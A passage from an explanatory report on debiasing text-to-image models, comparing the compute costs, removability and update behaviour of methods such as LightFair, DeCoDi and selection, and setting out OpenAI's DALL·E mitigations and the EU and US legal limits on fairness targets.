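| Reweighted training data | The whole training process | A reference set and a full training run | None | Repeat the training | Only someone who can retrain the model |

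### Time and memory

*LightFair* includes timings for six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | Numbers trained or edited | Seconds per training round | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | None | – | 0.118 |
| Distribution guidance | 8.2 million | 3.0 | 0.138 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 859.5 million | 10.8 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 18.3 million | 14.4 | 0.070 |
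| Fair Mapping | 0.8 million | 3.6 | 0.066 |
| LightFair | 3.7 million | 2.4 | 0.063 |

At 50 denoising steps, a picture would take about 3.2 seconds with LightFair, 5.9 with Fair Diffusion and 6.9 with distribution guidance. The training times are harder to compare because they cover only one round, and the methods may need different numbers of rounds. The parameter count of 859.5 million for Unified Concept Editing seems to include the whole main network, although the method changes only some matrices in its cross-attention layers.

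Memory can also be a constraint. Luan and colleagues measured their optimal-control method on very small pictures, using ten rounds of correction. In batches of 8, each picture took 0.91 seconds and the processor needed 1.2 GB of memory. In batches of 256, each picture took 0.20 seconds, but the processor needed 29.5 GB. A user short of memory can't simply choose a tiny batch, because the method estimates each group's share from the batch. For equal shares, about five pictures per group worked best. Using fewer rounds also saves time. In batches of 32, ten rounds took 0.26 seconds per picture and four took 0.11. Luan and colleagues found that six to twelve rounds were generally enough.

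Methods that need little computation may still need careful tuning. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, steer SDXL away from a written description of the overrepresented group. Their method, DeCoDi, adds an estimate for the description to the two noise estimates that ordinary guidance uses, and subtracts its effect:

guided estimate = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt) − γ]

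Here s is the guidance scale, and γ is mainly the difference between the estimate with the description and the estimate with no prompt. The researchers call the extra computation negligible, but a third estimate increases the main network's work by up to 50%.

GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. The one for nurses had more than twenty terms, including "ponytail" and "nurturing demeanor". Two people then labelled 200 pictures from each version of the model for each occupation:

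| Occupation and targeted group | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses: women | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Firefighters: White people | 88.5% | 11.3% |
| CEOs: elderly people | 55.8% | 0.5% |

DeCoDi's correction mostly replaced one skew with another, although Kupssinskü and colleagues present these results as greater diversity. Afterwards, 87% of the nurses were men and 87.5% of the CEOs were young. The share of nurses who were young also fell from 72% to 10%, although the correction targeted only gender. A user could get equal numbers of male and female nurses by applying DeCoDi to a random 57% of requests, since 0.43 × 99.5% + 0.57 × 13% ≈ 50% women. But finding that percentage requires generating and labelling pictures for each occupation, which DeCoDi's simple set-up seems to avoid.

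### Updates and switching off

Steering vectors and probes depend on the activations of one particular network, so developers have to fit them again for each new model. An embedding projection depends on the text encoder, so each encoder needs its own. Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen with two other encoders, and its gender score stayed about the same (0.57 compared with 0.56), so the approach seems to carry over.

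Jiang and colleagues rightly note that their selection software doesn't need redesigning when a provider updates its model, and that falling prices should make the extra queries more affordable. But an update can still change the number of queries needed. If it reduces women from 10% of the outputs to 2%, producing equal shares of women and men takes 25 queries per picture instead of 5.

Users of an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can remove an inference-time correction by skipping a step in the software. The developer can recommend a correction such as EquiSteer or FairImagen but can't make anyone run it. Fine-tuning puts the correction in the weights, so every copy of the model keeps it until someone trains that copy again.

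However, a fine-tuned change is easy to remove when the developer stores it separately. For example, leaving out LightFair's LoRA add-ons restores the original model. To make the correction hard to remove, a developer would have to merge the add-ons into the main weights and release only the merged version. Even then, users who had downloaded an earlier version could keep using it.

A company can apply an inference-time correction selectively, skipping it when a prompt asks for German soldiers in 1943, the kind of request that Gemini got wrong. If the company has merged the correction into the weights, it needs a second, uncorrected model for such prompts.

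Customers of a commercial service can't switch off the provider's own correction, and they may not know it exists. The source rates they measure describe the whole service, including any hidden changes to their prompts, so the rates can change even when the image model stays the same.

### A designer who needs 100 pictures

Suppose a designer needs pictures of 50 female and 50 male surgeons from a commercial model that draws women 10% of the time. Selection alone takes 0.5/0.1 = 5 queries per picture, or about 500 in total. This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 67, and 620 queries would be enough about 95% of the time. If each query cost four cents, the designer would pay about $20 instead of $4 for the 100 pictures. A person or a classifier would also have to label all 500 pictures generated.

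Naming the gender in the prompt reduces the cost if the model obeys. The software can ask for a woman or a man as needed, and repeat the request whenever the classifier finds the wrong gender. If the model obeys a share r₁ of the requests for women and r₂ of those for men, the expected number of queries is

50/r₁ + 50/r₂

| Prompts | Requests for women obeyed | Requests for men obeyed | Expected queries |
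|---|---|---|---|
| No gender named | – | – | 500 |
| Gender named | 20% | 100% | 300 |
| Gender named | 60% | 100% | 133 |
| Gender named | 97% | 97% | 103 |

The last row uses HiDream's rate for single headshots in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. For group photos, the rate was only 22%. If that rate held for both genders, the designer would need about 455 queries, almost as many as with selection alone. The designer could first try twenty prompts for each gender to see which rate is closer.

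Generating images from the plain prompt and selecting among them may still be worth the extra computation, because it keeps the model's usual mix of ages, clothes and settings among women. Prompting for a "female surgeon" may change that mix.

### A company that hosts its own model

A company with its own model can pay a one-off cost F for debiasing during training, or use a post-hoc method that adds a cost c to every picture. The post-hoc method costs c × N for N pictures, so training is cheaper once N exceeds F/c. If the post-hoc method also has a set-up cost S, the threshold is (F − S)/c.

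Shen and colleagues' gender fine-tuning took about 48 hours on eight processors, or 384 processor-hours. The table uses published timings to roughly estimate how many pictures a company would have to generate before that training used less processor time than each alternative. It assumes that an ordinary picture takes 3 seconds and 50 denoising steps.

| Alternative to fine-tuning | Extra time per picture | Pictures before fine-tuning is cheaper |
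|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding Steering (TES) | 34 seconds | About 41,000 |
| Selection, if women make up 10% | 12 seconds | About 115,000 |
| Fair Diffusion | 2.7 seconds | About 500,000 |
| Group terms added by simple software | Close to zero | Perhaps never |

The timings come from different studies and processors, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. They also leave out staff time, failed training runs and testing, which could easily cost more than the processors.

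Fair Mapping trains in 50 minutes, so it would use less total processor time than TES after only 88 pictures, but it did far less to balance the genders. The break-even point is useful only for comparing methods that correct the model well enough for the company's purpose.

The calculation also assumes that the model and the target stay fixed. Suppose the company replaces its model every three months and generates 100,000 pictures with each one. Fine-tuning each new model would take less processor time than TES, but more than selection or Fair Diffusion.

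Changing the target can require more training, just as changing the model can. LightFair can aim for unequal shares, and it has moved pictures of doctors from nine men for every woman towards ratios of 7:3 and 3:7. However, the target is part of the training loss, so each new target needs its own training run. With selection or optimal control, the company only has to enter different target rates, although optimal control still has to repeat its compute-intensive calculation for every batch.

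### What OpenAI did with DALL·E

OpenAI used both approaches for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained after the company removed graphic and explicit pictures from the data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. OpenAI developed a correction for this extra skew, so part of its debiasing took place before the model was finished. Anyone who filters training data for safety should therefore check how the filter affects the balance between groups.

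OpenAI later added a post-hoc correction to DALL·E 2. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the system applied it when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. For gender, this target is close to equal shares, but for race it is very different from an equal share for each classifier category.

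OpenAI reported that, after the change, users were twelve times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That is a large relative improvement, but the rate could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also can't be converted into a fairness discrepancy, because "diverse backgrounds" doesn't specify any proportions.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) announced that the next version would become part of ChatGPT. This put a language model between the user's request and the image generator. A provider with such a system can decide for each prompt whether to name a group, as FairT2I does, and change that policy without retraining the image model.

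### Legal limits on targets and classification

The European Union's AI Act matters here mainly because measuring bias can require sensitive data about real people. Under EU data protection law, sensitive data include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Act doesn't set target rates for how often a model should generate people from each group.

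Recruitment software generally counts as high-risk, while an image generator for illustrations normally does not. Even a recruitment company may struggle to show that collecting applicants' actual ethnicity is strictly necessary if it can measure racial bias by swapping the names on CVs, as Karvonen and Marks did.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would also delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and the member states can change the proposal, so a company that wants to rely on the wider permission has to check whether it is in force and on what terms.

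Labelling the perceived race of a doctor in a generated image raises fewer legal problems than labelling a real person's, because a face that matches no identifiable person is not normally personal data. Developers handle real people's data when they train the classifier on photographs or let users upload their own pictures for editing. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race or sexual orientation, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired data sets. A company should therefore get legal advice before running a race classifier on its customers' photographs, even if it is trying to improve fairness.

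In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles: truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy, and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and it cites pictures that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers.

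The order covers only federal purchases. Its definition of a language model refers to answers in natural language, so it is unclear whether the order covers a separate image generator. It is more likely to cover a chatbot that also generates images.

The order doesn't prohibit counting groups in a model's outputs, but it makes a hidden target risky for a company that sells to the government. A rule that half of all generated engineers must be women, for example, could look like a built-in ideological judgment. The company would have a stronger case if the agency chose the target and could see the setting, as in Nizam and Davis's system. This favours post-hoc methods for companies with both government and private customers, since they can offer one model with different settings. If they merged a target into the weights, they would have to maintain a separate model for each target.
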